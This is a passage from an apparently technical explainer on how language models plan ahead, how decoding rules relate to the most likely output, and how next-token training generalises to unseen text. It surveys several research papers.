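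They then changed these features in the original network. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features had been promoting the comparison "like a", which leads naturally to an animal. Adding a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme with anything in the couplet, could make the line end with "green". Changing the features worked at the line break but had no effect at the other positions tested.

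Across 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the planned word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the silver moon's gentle light, the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests the feature carries some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

This is causal evidence that the network represented a possible ending early and used it to shape the words in between, but the sample is small. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, possibly because the model doesn't always plan or because the replacement model misses some of the features. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are a biased selection. Claude 3.5 Haiku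 had also gone through post-training, so the experiment can't show that next-token training alone produces this behaviour.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using a much simpler method. They averaged a model's activity at the end of first lines that shared one rhyme sound and subtracted the average for lines with another. They then scaled up the difference and added it at a single token while the model processed a new first line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most of the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

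They separate forward planning, which creates an early representation of the goal, from backward planning, which uses it to choose the words that lead there. They also tested backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second line, then letting the model fill in the last word again. The remaining text, "And stood for years, enduring every", doesn't show that the line should rhyme with "-ick". If the model still writes "trick" more often than chance, the earlier words must have been leading up to the rhyme. All the models, including base models, beat chance on this test, so the skill doesn't depend on post-training.

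The same study used questions whose answers need "a" or "an". A model that is about to answer "elephant" has to write "an" first. Steering the model towards a different noun at the question mark could change both the noun and the article. As in the tree at the start of the section, the probability of "an" is the total probability of all the answers that begin with it. Here, the network's representation of the likely answer contributes to that probability.

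Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in the models they studied, but *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives reason to read this narrowly. Ma and Rui studied rhyming couplets in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families at more than ten sizes. A linear probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, more clearly in larger models. To test whether the information at the line break affected the rhyme, they used activation patching, which replaces a network's activity at one position with its activity from a different run. Only Gemma 3 27B relied on that information. In that model, the position controlling the rhyme shifted from the last word of the first line to the line break at around layer 30.

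The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Maar and colleagues steered at either the last word of the first line or the line break, whichever worked better. Steering at the last word may make the network treat the line as if it had ended in a different sound. The network could then attend to that word each time it generates a token and favour words that lead towards a suitable rhyme, without storing a plan at the line break. The words in between would still lead up to the ending, as they did in the deletion test. So there is good evidence that models write towards a rhyme, but much weaker evidence that they commonly store a chosen ending in advance.

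### Representing the future and searching through it

In the carrot couplet, the network had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at once. Both possible endings influenced the same computation, without the network composing either line first. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to comparing alternatives, but it is still far from a search, which would write out a line ending in each word, score both lines and keep the better one.

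A single prediction also couldn't search very far, because a fixed amount of computation can't cover a number of continuations that grows exponentially. Maar and colleagues cite a 2024 objection by Kambhampati and colleagues that a system that spends constant time on each token can't do principled reasoning on its own. The objection is right if principled reasoning means examining every continuation, but it doesn't rule out a learned estimate. After thousands of games, a chess player can recognise a strong position without playing out the moves, but will sometimes be wrong in positions where only calculation would help. A soft value inside a language model would have to be this kind of estimate.

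Some researchers have built lookahead into the model itself. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes a model that samples possible continuations and examines them before predicting the next token. On several tasks, it outperformed ordinary transformers that had more weights. According to the paper, the gain on some tasks may come from the extra computation rather than the content of the sampled text. *Thinking into the Future*, by Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, criticizes ordinary generation for committing to one token at every step without exploring several continuations, and proposes a training method that adds lookahead inside the network.

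An unmodified model can also search by writing out alternatives. It can draft one line, draft another, and choose between them, because the drafts become part of the prefix for later predictions. Maar and colleagues call planning explicit when the plan appears in the model's output, as it does here. Explicit planning lets the model use more computation on a hard choice, but it covers only the few alternatives that the model writes down.

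## Does the model write the text it considers most likely?

A model usually doesn't write the text it considers most likely, and next-token training doesn't teach it to. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of text, so in the A/B tree the best possible model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the one text that starts with A and 0.1 to each of the six that start with B. A model that could only write the most likely text would assign the other six a probability of zero, and its loss would be infinite because those six make up 60% of the data.

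The mode is the complete continuation with the highest probability under the model. Ordinary sampling from a perfect model of the tree produces the mode 40% of the time, as often as it occurs in the data. When thousands of answers are acceptable, even the most likely one may have a probability below one in a thousand, so sampling will rarely produce it. A system meant to write the mode has to search for it, and the usual decoding rules search very little.

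### What the decoding rules examine

Greedy choice takes B in the tree and ends with a text of probability 0.1. It misses the text of probability 0.4 because it discards A before computing the probabilities of what follows.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called the beam size. At each step it extends each of them with every possible token and keeps only the most probable results. With a beam size of two, it keeps both A and B, finds that the text through A has a probability of 0.4, and returns the mode. But it would miss the mode if A had a probability of 0.3 and two other tokens had 0.35 each, with their probability split among many completions, because it would drop A at the first step.

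Lowering the temperature raises every next-token probability to a power and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The power is 2 at a temperature of 0.5 and 4 at 0.25. In the tree, this makes the likeliest text less common. A's share falls from 0.40 to 0.31 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.16 at 0.25, because the calculation uses A's total and B's total, even though B's is split six ways.

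Truncated sampling has two common forms. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens at each position. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. After "So long and thanks for", where the four words had probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08, top-k with k = 2 keeps "all" and "the". Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps three words and raises their probabilities to .48, .36 and .16. In the A/B tree, top-p with p = 0.5 keeps only B, so it can never generate the mode.

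### What exact search found

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, computed the mode for machine translation without listing every possible text. Each added token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so a partial text can only become less probable as it grows. Their program used beam search to find one complete translation, then explored the alternatives and abandoned any partial translation whose probability had fallen below that of the best complete one. This search is guaranteed to find the mode if it finishes, and it usually does because most partial translations fall below the threshold early.

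They applied it to a transformer that translated 2,169 news sentences from English to German. The BLEU score measures how much the word sequences in a translation overlap with those in a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Decoding rule | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
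| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most likely translation was empty, containing only the end-of-sentence token. This was almost always the case for source sentences longer than 40 tokens. A larger and better transformer still assigned the highest probability to the empty translation for 25.8% of the sentences. Beam search produced decent translations because it failed to find the most likely output, and Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such a system "requires just the right amount of beam search errors".

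The problem came mainly from comparing texts of different lengths. When the search had to produce a translation at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the most likely translations were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. The most likely translations were good when the search had to match the length of the human translation. On the 48% of sentences where this was computationally feasible, exact search scored 37.9 and beam search 37.0.

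In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) linked the problem to how many acceptable answers an input has. They trained the same kind of transformer, with 121 million weights, on translation and on correcting grammatical errors. A sentence has many good translations but few good corrections, which they confirmed by measuring how much human answers to the same input differed.

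Translation quality peaked at a beam size of 4 and dropped sharply with larger beams, while the quality of grammar corrections levelled off at a beam size of about 10. In translation, beam search failed to find the mode (the model's most likely output) for more than a fifth of the sentences in every language pair, even with a beam size of 500. In grammar correction, it always found the mode with beam sizes above 10. The grammar model assigned 40% of the probability to its most likely correction on average, whereas the thousand most likely translations together rarely reached half.

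General language models have the same defect. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran the exact search on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta with 7 billion weights, for 1,000 instructions. Its mode was empty for 70.7% of them, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning on full responses evidently helped, but some of the non-empty modes were bad in new ways. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of the instructions, and Guanaco's often copied part of the prompt. Most of the instructions for which the original LLaMA had a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer, which agrees with the contrast between grammar and translation.

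### Why a good model can have a bad mode

Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfect model could have an empty mode. For example, a sentence might have 20 equally good translations, while a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten equally likely bad outputs instead. Each good translation then has a probability of (1 − ε)/20, and each bad output has a probability of ε/10, so a bad output becomes the mode only if ε is above one third.

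If we replace the sentence with a scientific paper that has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, each good abstract is so unlikely that a bad output becomes the most likely one once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model's most likely output would be bad, but sampling from the model would produce a bad output only once in a trillion attempts.

When a working translation model was given a Chinese headline about a bomb attack in Thailand, its single most likely output was empty text, with a log-probability of −7.91, or about one chance in 2,700. The most likely twelve-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had a log-probability of −9.60, or about one in 15,000. The model was overwhelmingly likely to write something, but it divided that probability among so many wordings that none was as likely as the empty text.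 On longer inputs, the probability of an empty output fell, but much more slowly than the probability of any one good translation.

This account doesn't rule out errors in real models. A 1 in 2,700 chance of writing nothing may be too high, and Yoshida and colleagues say that current models don't fit their data perfectly. But the account does mean that a bad mode is poor evidence about the text a model normally writes.

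Even in clean data, the most likely sequence can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but its probability is about 7 × 10⁻²³, and real sequences contain about 60 heads. Ordinary text also regularly includes less likely words, so a rule that avoids them all will produce text unlike the data. In the best-known case, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) found that beam search made GPT-2 produce degenerate text, such as phrases repeated over and over. The coin example shows why more probable text need not be more natural, but it doesn't explain the repetition.

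### Truncation as a correction

Sampling avoids the problem of a bad mode, but it can produce errors that the mode would not contain. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a perfect model of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelt. Its samples would contain ten errors on average, and only about one story in 38,000 would have none. (The paper gives the chance of an error-free story as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is misspelt.) The mode would have no errors, because each word is more likely to be spelt correctly than not.

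Next-token training tends to produce a mild form of this problem, because the forward KL divergence only slightly penalizes a model that hedges by spreading a little probability over tokens that don't fit. Misplacing 3% of the probability at each position adds very little to the loss. But when the model samples a hundred tokens, there is a 95% chance that at least one comes from that 3%, and the model must then continue from it.

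Truncated sampling removes the hedge when the model writes, so it corrects for a known bias in the training objective as well as making text more predictable. The correction is crude because it cuts tokens by probability, which can remove an apt but unusual word along with the nonsense. Top-k also keeps the same number of tokens at every position. After "The", hundreds of nouns may be sensible, and a k of 50 would remove most of them. After "The Origin of Species was written by Charles", the same k would keep dozens of wrong names. Top-p adapts by keeping many tokens when the probability is spread out and few when it is concentrated.

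Yoshida and colleagues note that search has no equally standard fix, and they tried to develop one. They looked for the most likely text among those with a desirable property, such as a particular length. For translation and short stories, these texts were nearly always fluent when the required length was long enough for a sentence. For LLaMA-7B, they trained a classifier to predict whether a partial response would turn out well and used it to guide beam search. Human raters preferred the guided output in 55.0% of cases and ordinary beam search in 30.5%. The classifier was trained on scores from a separate reward model, so part of the improvement may come from the information about quality in those scores rather than from avoiding bad modes.

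### Which rule suits which goal

In *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, Trauger and Tewari (2025) asked which decoding rule is best if the next-token probabilities are exactly right. The best rule depends on what the text is for, and they compared two goals.

One goal, associated with creative writing, is to imitate the distribution of real text. The measure of success is the cross-entropy between real texts and the distribution of texts that the rule generates. Plain sampling is optimal for every distribution. Any deterministic rule, such as greedy choice or beam search, has an infinite loss unless only one text is possible. Sampling at a temperature other than 1 is also suboptimal unless all the texts are equally likely or only one is possible.

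The other goal, which they connect with retrieving information, is to give the right answer. Here they count the stretches of N consecutive tokens in which the output differs from the true text. If N is the length of the whole text, only an exact match counts, and the best output is the mode. If N is 1, each token counts separately, and the best output can be a text that never occurs. In the A/B tree, suppose each text has two tokens, with only X following A and six other tokens following B. The most probable first token is B, at 0.6, and the most probable second token is X, at 0.4. "B X" therefore gets the most tokens right on average, even though X never follows B.

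Any randomness works against this goal, because sampling will sometimes draw a worse output. But no efficient rule finds the best output for every distribution. If all the next-token probabilities are equal, a rule must check every possible text to confirm which is best, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. The exact searches on translation models finished only because those models' probabilities were far from equal.

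Looking a few tokens ahead doesn't reliably solve this either. Trauger and Tewari prove that for any two lookahead distances shorter than the whole text, there are distributions where the shorter one finds the best output and the longer one doesn't. They also tested lookahead rules on small random processes with up to eight symbols and eight steps. When each token counted separately, the rules chose a worse output about 10% of the time, even on short sequences with very concentrated probabilities.

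The case for plain sampling holds only if the model is a perfect predictor. Real models assign too much probability to some unlikely tokens, so plain sampling reproduces their errors along with their knowledge. Truncation methods such as top-k and top-p, which exclude the least likely tokens, may bring the output closer to real text. Trauger and Tewari leave these two methods to future work.

### Favouring likelier whole texts

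Karan and Du (2025) reported in *Reasoning with Sampling* that strongly favouring probable texts can help on reasoning problems, even though a model's most probable text can be empty. They raised the probability of each complete text to a power α and rescaled the results to get what they call the power distribution.

The power distribution differs from a low temperature, which raises each next-token probability to a power separately. With α = 2 in the A/B tree, the text through A has weight 0.4² = 0.16, and the six through B have weight 0.1² = 0.01 each, or 0.06 together. A's share is therefore 0.73, whereas the matching temperature of 0.5 reduced it to 0.31. The power distribution favours a token that leads to one very likely text over a token that leads to many unlikely ones. Karan and Du argue that this matters in reasoning, where a single wrong token can look good on average but lead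 only to poor continuations.

The model can't sample from this distribution directly. The correct weight for a token is its probability raised to the power α, multiplied by the sum of the probabilities of all its possible continuations, each also raised to α. With α = 2, that sum is 1 for A, which has one completion, and 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6 for B, which has six equally likely ones. Training gave the model the sums over future text for the original distribution, but not for the sharpened one. A program that sharpens whole texts therefore has to do some of the searching that next-token training made unnecessary for the original distribution.

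Karan and Du did this by repeated rewriting. Their program generates a block of text, picks a random position, and has the model rewrite everything from there on. It then compares the probabilities of the two versions and decides at random whether to accept the new one, with a bias towards the likelier version. After ten attempts it adds the next block. With enough attempts the results would follow the power distribution exactly. At α = 4, the method generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. These are the scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems:

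| Model | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% |

Most of the gain came from the low temperature, which takes no extra compute. Power sampling added another 3 to 8 points. It also helped on programming and science questions. On general requests, however, it clearly beat the low temperature for one Qwen model but did slightly worse for Phi.

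Other groups soon reported similar gains with faster methods. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) estimates the missing factor from short rollouts and reports keeping the improvement with less than a tenth of the delay. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many partial texts in parallel, copies the ones with the highest weights, and reports matching or beating the rewriting method on four benchmarks at up to 17.6 times the speed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) still rewrites text, but mostly where the model is uncertain.

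These papers all propose their own power samplers, so the most useful check comes from critics. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, reproduced the gain. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, they measured 63.1% accuracy at a temperature of 0.25 and 70.6% with the method from *Power-SMC*. But they found that the existing samplers remain far from the power distribution. In one run with 64 parallel texts, the weights became so unequal within 64 tokens that the texts were equivalent to only about eight independent samples.

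They then tried a much simpler rule. The model wrote 16 drafts at a low temperature, and after every 64 tokens they kept and copied the four most probable. This scored 70.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from selecting probable drafts rather than from sampling the power distribution accurately.

To see what accurate sampling would do, Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short responses, and they report no accuracy for it. They attribute the collapse to shorter texts having higher probabilities, and say the earlier samplers avoided it because they never converged. The post-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B reached 78.4% accuracy, up from 75.4% at a low temperature. Phi-3.5-mini reached 43.6%, below the 46.6% it achieved with the method from *Power-SMC*.

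The empty modes and the better reasoning can both be real because the exact searches compared every text with the empty one, while the practical samplers choose only among drafts that the model is likely to write. Karan and Du's program, for instance, has the model write at a temperature of 0.25. If the most likely first token has a probability of 0.5 and the end token has 0.001, the model will stop immediately less than once in 60 billion attempts. The samplers also compare mostly drafts of similar length, and the translation experiments showed that the most likely text of a suitable length is usually good. Responses from Karan and Du's program averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling.

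A comparison by Talwar and colleagues supports this explanation. They generated several complete drafts with the base Qwen2.5-7B and chose one by its probability. Choosing by total log-probability, which favours short drafts, scored 62.6%, slightly worse than a single low-temperature draft. Choosing by average log-probability per token scored 67.2%. Among reasonable drafts, therefore, probability provides some information about whether the reasoning is correct, but comparing drafts of different lengths by their totals loses part of that information.

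### How post-training narrows the choice

Post-training concentrates probability on fewer next tokens. Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, measured this with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. Ten equally likely tokens give a branching factor of 10, and the four unequally likely tokens after "So long and thanks for" give about 3.4. Post-training reduced it by as much as a factor of ten, for example from 12 to 1.2. They also found that the branching factor often falls as a response goes on. They suggest that post-trained models are less sensitive to the choice of decoding rule because their probabilities are more concentrated.

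Talwar and colleagues found the same pattern. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 raised the base Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 from 39.0% to 63.1%, but the post-trained version's score only from 73.1% to 75.4%. The post-trained model also had less room to improve, so its narrower distribution may not explain the whole difference.

Even when a model has few likely tokens to choose from at each step, it can still write many different texts. If the branching factor stayed at 1.2 for a hundred tokens, there would be about 80 million effective continuations, compared with about 10¹⁰⁸ at a factor of 12. An assistant that samples a response of that length will therefore seldom write the most likely one, although it may well do so when the answer is a single word.

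## How does training set the probability of text the model has never seen?

A neural network uses the same weights for every prefix, so training on one text also changes its predictions after prefixes that never occurred in training, whereas in a lookup table it would change only the predictions after that text's own prefixes. Nearly all the probability that a model gives to new text comes from this indirect effect.

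### How one update reaches other text

The mechanism is visible in a very small network that turns each prefix into a unit-length hidden vector, then multiplies that vector by a matrix with one row per token to get the logits. If training changes only the matrix, an update on one prefix changes the logits after any other prefix by the same amounts as it changes the logits after the first, multiplied by the dot product of the two hidden vectors. The dot product is 1 if the vectors are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

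In the earlier example, one update on "She opened the letter" raised the logit of "letter" by 0.70 and lowered the logit of "door" by 0.50. The next table adds other prefixes with made-up similarities. Before the update, the model assigns "letter" a probability of 0.30 and "door" a probability of 0.50 after every prefix.

| Prefix | Similarity to the trained prefix | "letter" after | "door" after |
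|---|---|---|---|
| She opened the | 1 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| He unsealed the | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| They painted the | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Any other prefix in a lookup table | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

After training, "letter" is the most probable continuation of "He unsealed the", even though that phrase may never have occurred in the training text. The same thing happens at later positions, so training can raise the probability of almost every token in a new sentence such as "He unsealed the letter and read it twice."

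In a real network, training also moves the hidden vector towards the vector of the observed token, which raises the logits of tokens with similar vectors. Training on a sentence about a letter can therefore raise the logit of "envelope", although the update's direct effect is to lower it.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give the general formula. If the model takes a small step of size η on prefix x with observed token y, the log-probabilities of all tokens after another prefix x′ change by approximately

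Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

G is the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit after x. K measures how much a weight change that moves the logits after x also moves the logits after x′. It is zero in a lookup table whenever x and x′ differ, and it is the dot product in the small network above. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, accounting for the softmax denominator. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls G, K and A the prediction gap, the similarity and the normalisation.

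The formula covers one prediction, but a response contains many, each with its own prefix. For this reason, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the formula to study why models refuse harmless requests, considers only the first token of the response. K can also change as the network learns, but *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

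The shared weights that let a model apply what it learned from one example to another may also cause mistakes. After fine-tuning, a model may answer question A with phrases or facts from the answer it learned for question B. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* hypothesizes that this happens because training on B's answer also changes the model's responses to A.

In Ren and Sutherland's "squeezing effect", training that lowers the probability of an unlikely token can also lower the probability of other tokens and shift it to the most likely one. Direct preference optimisation, a post-training method, is meant to raise the probability of preferred responses and lower that of rejected ones, but running it for too long can make even the preferred responses less likely. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, and an update of size 1 pushes down the last one. Its logit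 falls by 0.99, and the other logits rise by 0.90, 0.05 and 0.04. The new probabilities are 0.958, 0.023, 0.018 and 0.002. The update didn't penalise the second and third tokens, but they lost more than half of their probability to the first, so a good response that depends on one of them also becomes less likely.

### Which solution gradient descent finds

Many settings of the weights can fit the training text equally well but give different probabilities to new text. For example, the hidden vectors of prefixes could be points on a plane, with "door" always following the points on the left and "letter" always following the points on the right. Many straight lines separate the two groups, and with any of them, scaling up the weights can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero. But for a new point in the gap between the groups, which word is more probable depends on the line.

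For linear models, gradient descent tends towards the line with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training points, according to a theorem by Soudry and colleagues that *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) restates. The loss does not require a large margin. This tendency is an example of implicit bias, a preference among equally good solutions that comes from the training procedure.

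In real text, several tokens can follow the same prefix, so a model has to match how often each one occurs as well as separate them from the tokens that never do. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyzes this case for a model with fixed hidden vectors and a trainable last layer. It assumes that only a few tokens ever follow each prefix and that the hidden vectors allow the loss to approach its lower limit, the entropy of the data.

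Suppose that in the training data "door" follows a prefix 60 times, "letter" follows it 40 times, and "cloud" never does. Gradient descent makes the logits of "door" and "letter" differ by the logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. Matching the counts would also require giving "cloud" a probability of zero, which softmax can't produce, so the weights keep growing in the direction that gives the largest margin between tokens that follow each prefix and tokens that don't. Because the last layer applies to every hidden vector, this direction also affects what the model predicts after new prefixes.

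Thrampoulidis takes the hidden vectors as given, but in a real network most of the generalisation probably depends on them. A large margin will extend the prediction for "She opened the" to "He unsealed the" if the network places the two close together, but not if it places them far apart. The result also describes where the weights end up after unlimited training on the same prefixes, whereas pretraining goes through most text only a few times. Proofs about training a transformer's attention address much narrower problems. For instance, *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) studies two yes-or-no questions about strings of symbols.

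Ren finds some evidence that networks learn simple, structured mappings faster than arbitrary ones. This fits the formula above, because examples that follow a common rule push the shared weights in the same direction, while the effects of unrelated exceptions partly cancel.

### What the 2026 generalisation bounds prove

A generalisation bound limits how badly a trained model can do on new text from the same source. Without assumptions about the text, no bound can guarantee much better results than counting which tokens follow each prefix. Counting does poorly because there are more possible prefixes of just three tokens than there are tokens in the largest corpora.

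Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, therefore start with a mathematical model of text. Each token has two vectors, φ₁ and φ₂. The probability that token w comes next is proportional to

exp(g · φ₁(w) + h · φ₂(w))

where g and h are both functions of the last few tokens. The function g is the same for all documents and represents general patterns of the language, such as "nice" or "bad" after "Yesterday, the weather was". The function h is drawn afresh for each document and represents its context. In a story about friends in a bar, h makes "beer" more likely after "ordered a". The transformer never receives h and has to infer it from the document so far.

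The crucial assumption is that g and h are smooth, so that similar token vectors lead to similar predictions. In the paper's example, "I am very glad to" and "I feel really happy to" should have similar continuations. The proof also requires independent documents, φ₂ vectors spread almost evenly over a sphere, and a transformer that reaches the exact minimum of the training loss. In the theory, this loss is computed only on the last token of each document.

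Under these conditions, the expected KL divergence from the true next-token distribution to the model's is at most of the order of

W/n + n^(−a) + T^(−b) + W^(−c)

apart from logarithmic factors. W is the vocabulary size, n is the number of training documents and T is their length. The exponents a, b and c are positive and depend on the smoothness of the functions and the number of dimensions. The first term is the cost of learning the token vectors, and the second is the cost of learning the general patterns. The third is the cost of inferring the context, which shrinks as the document gets longer, and the last arises because there are only finitely many tokens.

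This proves that a transformer can learn from similar prefixes when similarity is informative, but it doesn't explain why the amounts of data used in practice are enough. If g has a smoothness of 1 and takes three ten-dimensional tokens as input, the exponent a is 2/(2 + 30), or 1/16, so halving the second term would take 65,536 times as many documents. Kong and colleagues note that the rate improves if g has a simpler structure, such as depending on only a few dimensions at a time. They also say that their model of text is not meant to generate it. In real text, most tokens have a negligible probability at any given position, but their limits on g and h rule this out.

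Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, make weaker assumptions about the data and prove something different. They assume that each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones and that the model's logits lie between −B and B. The data don't have to come from a process that the model could represent. Their tighter bound on the gap between the loss on new text and the loss on training text is

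gap ≤ (2B + log W) × √(τI / 2NT)

N is the number of training sequences and T is their length. I is the mutual information between the training data and the weights, or roughly how much someone could learn about the particular training texts from the weights. The mixing time τ measures how slowly the influence of earlier text fades. A model that has learned general patterns has a smaller I than one that has memorised its texts, so its gap is smaller. But a small gap doesn't guarantee good predictions, because a model whose weights don't depend on the training data has no gap even if it predicts badly.

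The formula is far from practical. With logits between −10 and 10, a vocabulary of 8,000 and prefixes of 128 tokens, it guarantees a gap below 1 only if the weights hold less than about one bit of information for every 150,000 training tokens. Trained language models almost certainly hold far more, and even this limit assumes the easiest case, in which tokens are independent of one another.

Kavian and colleagues also trained small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with prefixes of 2 to 128 tokens. Longer prefixes reduced the loss on new text but reduced the training loss more, so the gap between the two widened. Both bounds are about average loss and don't address coverage, which depends on whether good responses get enough probability to turn up in sampling.

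### Comparing a model with its training text

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) measures how closely real models' next-token probabilities match the frequencies in their training corpus. An exact match would give the lowest loss. Izzo used the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights, because their training text is public. He measured the gap between the two distributions by total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other.

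In a random sample, almost every prefix would have occurred only once, so he took equal numbers of prefixes from several ranges of length and frequency. For 20% of these prefixes, the model matched the frequencies almost perfectly, with a difference of at most 0.0056. Most of the best matches were templates and pieces of code that occur many times and always continue in the same way. Agreement generally improved with larger models and more training.

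Rare prefixes show generalisation most clearly. "There are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurred once in the corpus, so a lookup table would give its one recorded continuation a probability of 1. The 12-billion-weight model gave that continuation almost no probability and spread its prediction over many tokens. Its prediction differed greatly from the corpus frequencies but was much better. In contrast, the model gave a fair amount of probability to the continuations of some equally rare prefixes, such as lines of an error report or items in a numbered list. Izzo attributes this to general patterns learned from other text, because the exact sequences are too rare for the model to have memorised them.

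Izzo's tests of position are further evidence. Pythia was trained on chunks of about 2,000 tokens, so a short phrase from the middle of a chunk always had other text before it. The model seldom had to predict what follows such a phrase without earlier text. When Izzo gave it these phrases on their own, its predictions fitted frequencies from the middle of chunks about as well as frequencies from the beginning. The model had generalised across positions, although the loss didn't require it.

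Some of the mismatches are real errors, including those on certain prefixes that occur more than 10,000 times but have many possible continuations. For example, the Java code "private String" after the annotation "@Expose" occurs 14,151 times and can precede almost any variable name, and the difference there was 0.79. Among frequent prefixes, the fit was worse when the continuations were more varied, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for the largest model. The model fitted longer prefixes of this kind better.

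Izzo tested two possible explanations for the mismatch between the models and the frequencies. The last layer can express only a limited range of logit patterns, but this doesn't explain most of the mismatch, because a layer of the same size with freely chosen hidden vectors could fit about 84,000 of these distributions much better than any trained model did. Randomness in training doesn't explain most of it either, at least in the larger models he compared, because models trained with different starting weights and a different order of text were closer to one another than to the frequencies. The models seem to smooth the data in a consistent way, as expected if the network's design and the training procedure favour certain solutions.

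These models are small by current standards, and the two largest had a faulty setting for their initial weights. The comparison also covers only prefixes that occur in the corpus, because the rest have no frequencies to compare against.

### Where misplaced probability goes

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so it is hard to tell whether a model gives a new sentence too much probability or too little. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem with an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language, so they could calculate the true probability of every sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences sampled from this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

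The new models gave the test sentences too little probability on average. This is expected, because the average shortfall in log-probability over sentences drawn from the true distribution is the forward KL divergence, which is positive for any imperfect model. The shortfall was also larger for rarer sentences, which is more informative. Length may explain some of this, because rarer sentences tend to be longer and errors add up over more positions.

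After about five passes through the data, one of the models had almost exactly the right probabilities for the training sentences, but its errors on new sentences remained. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the errors at first, and then the improvement levelled off.

The common sentences did not account for the missing probability. To find it, LeBrun and colleagues altered the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing random tokens, up to 30 times each. As the number of changes increased, the model went from underestimating the sentences' probability to overestimating it. The model had shifted probability from rare but well-formed sentences to malformed ones.

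This fits the forward KL divergence's weak penalty on misplaced probability, and Izzo's finding that when Pythia's predictions didn't match the frequencies, they were usually too spread out and seldom confidently wrong. The models in the experiment were small, and LeBrun and colleagues warn that their artificial language is probably less structured than a natural one. The size of the effect in current models is unknown.

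### When the right answer is unlikely text

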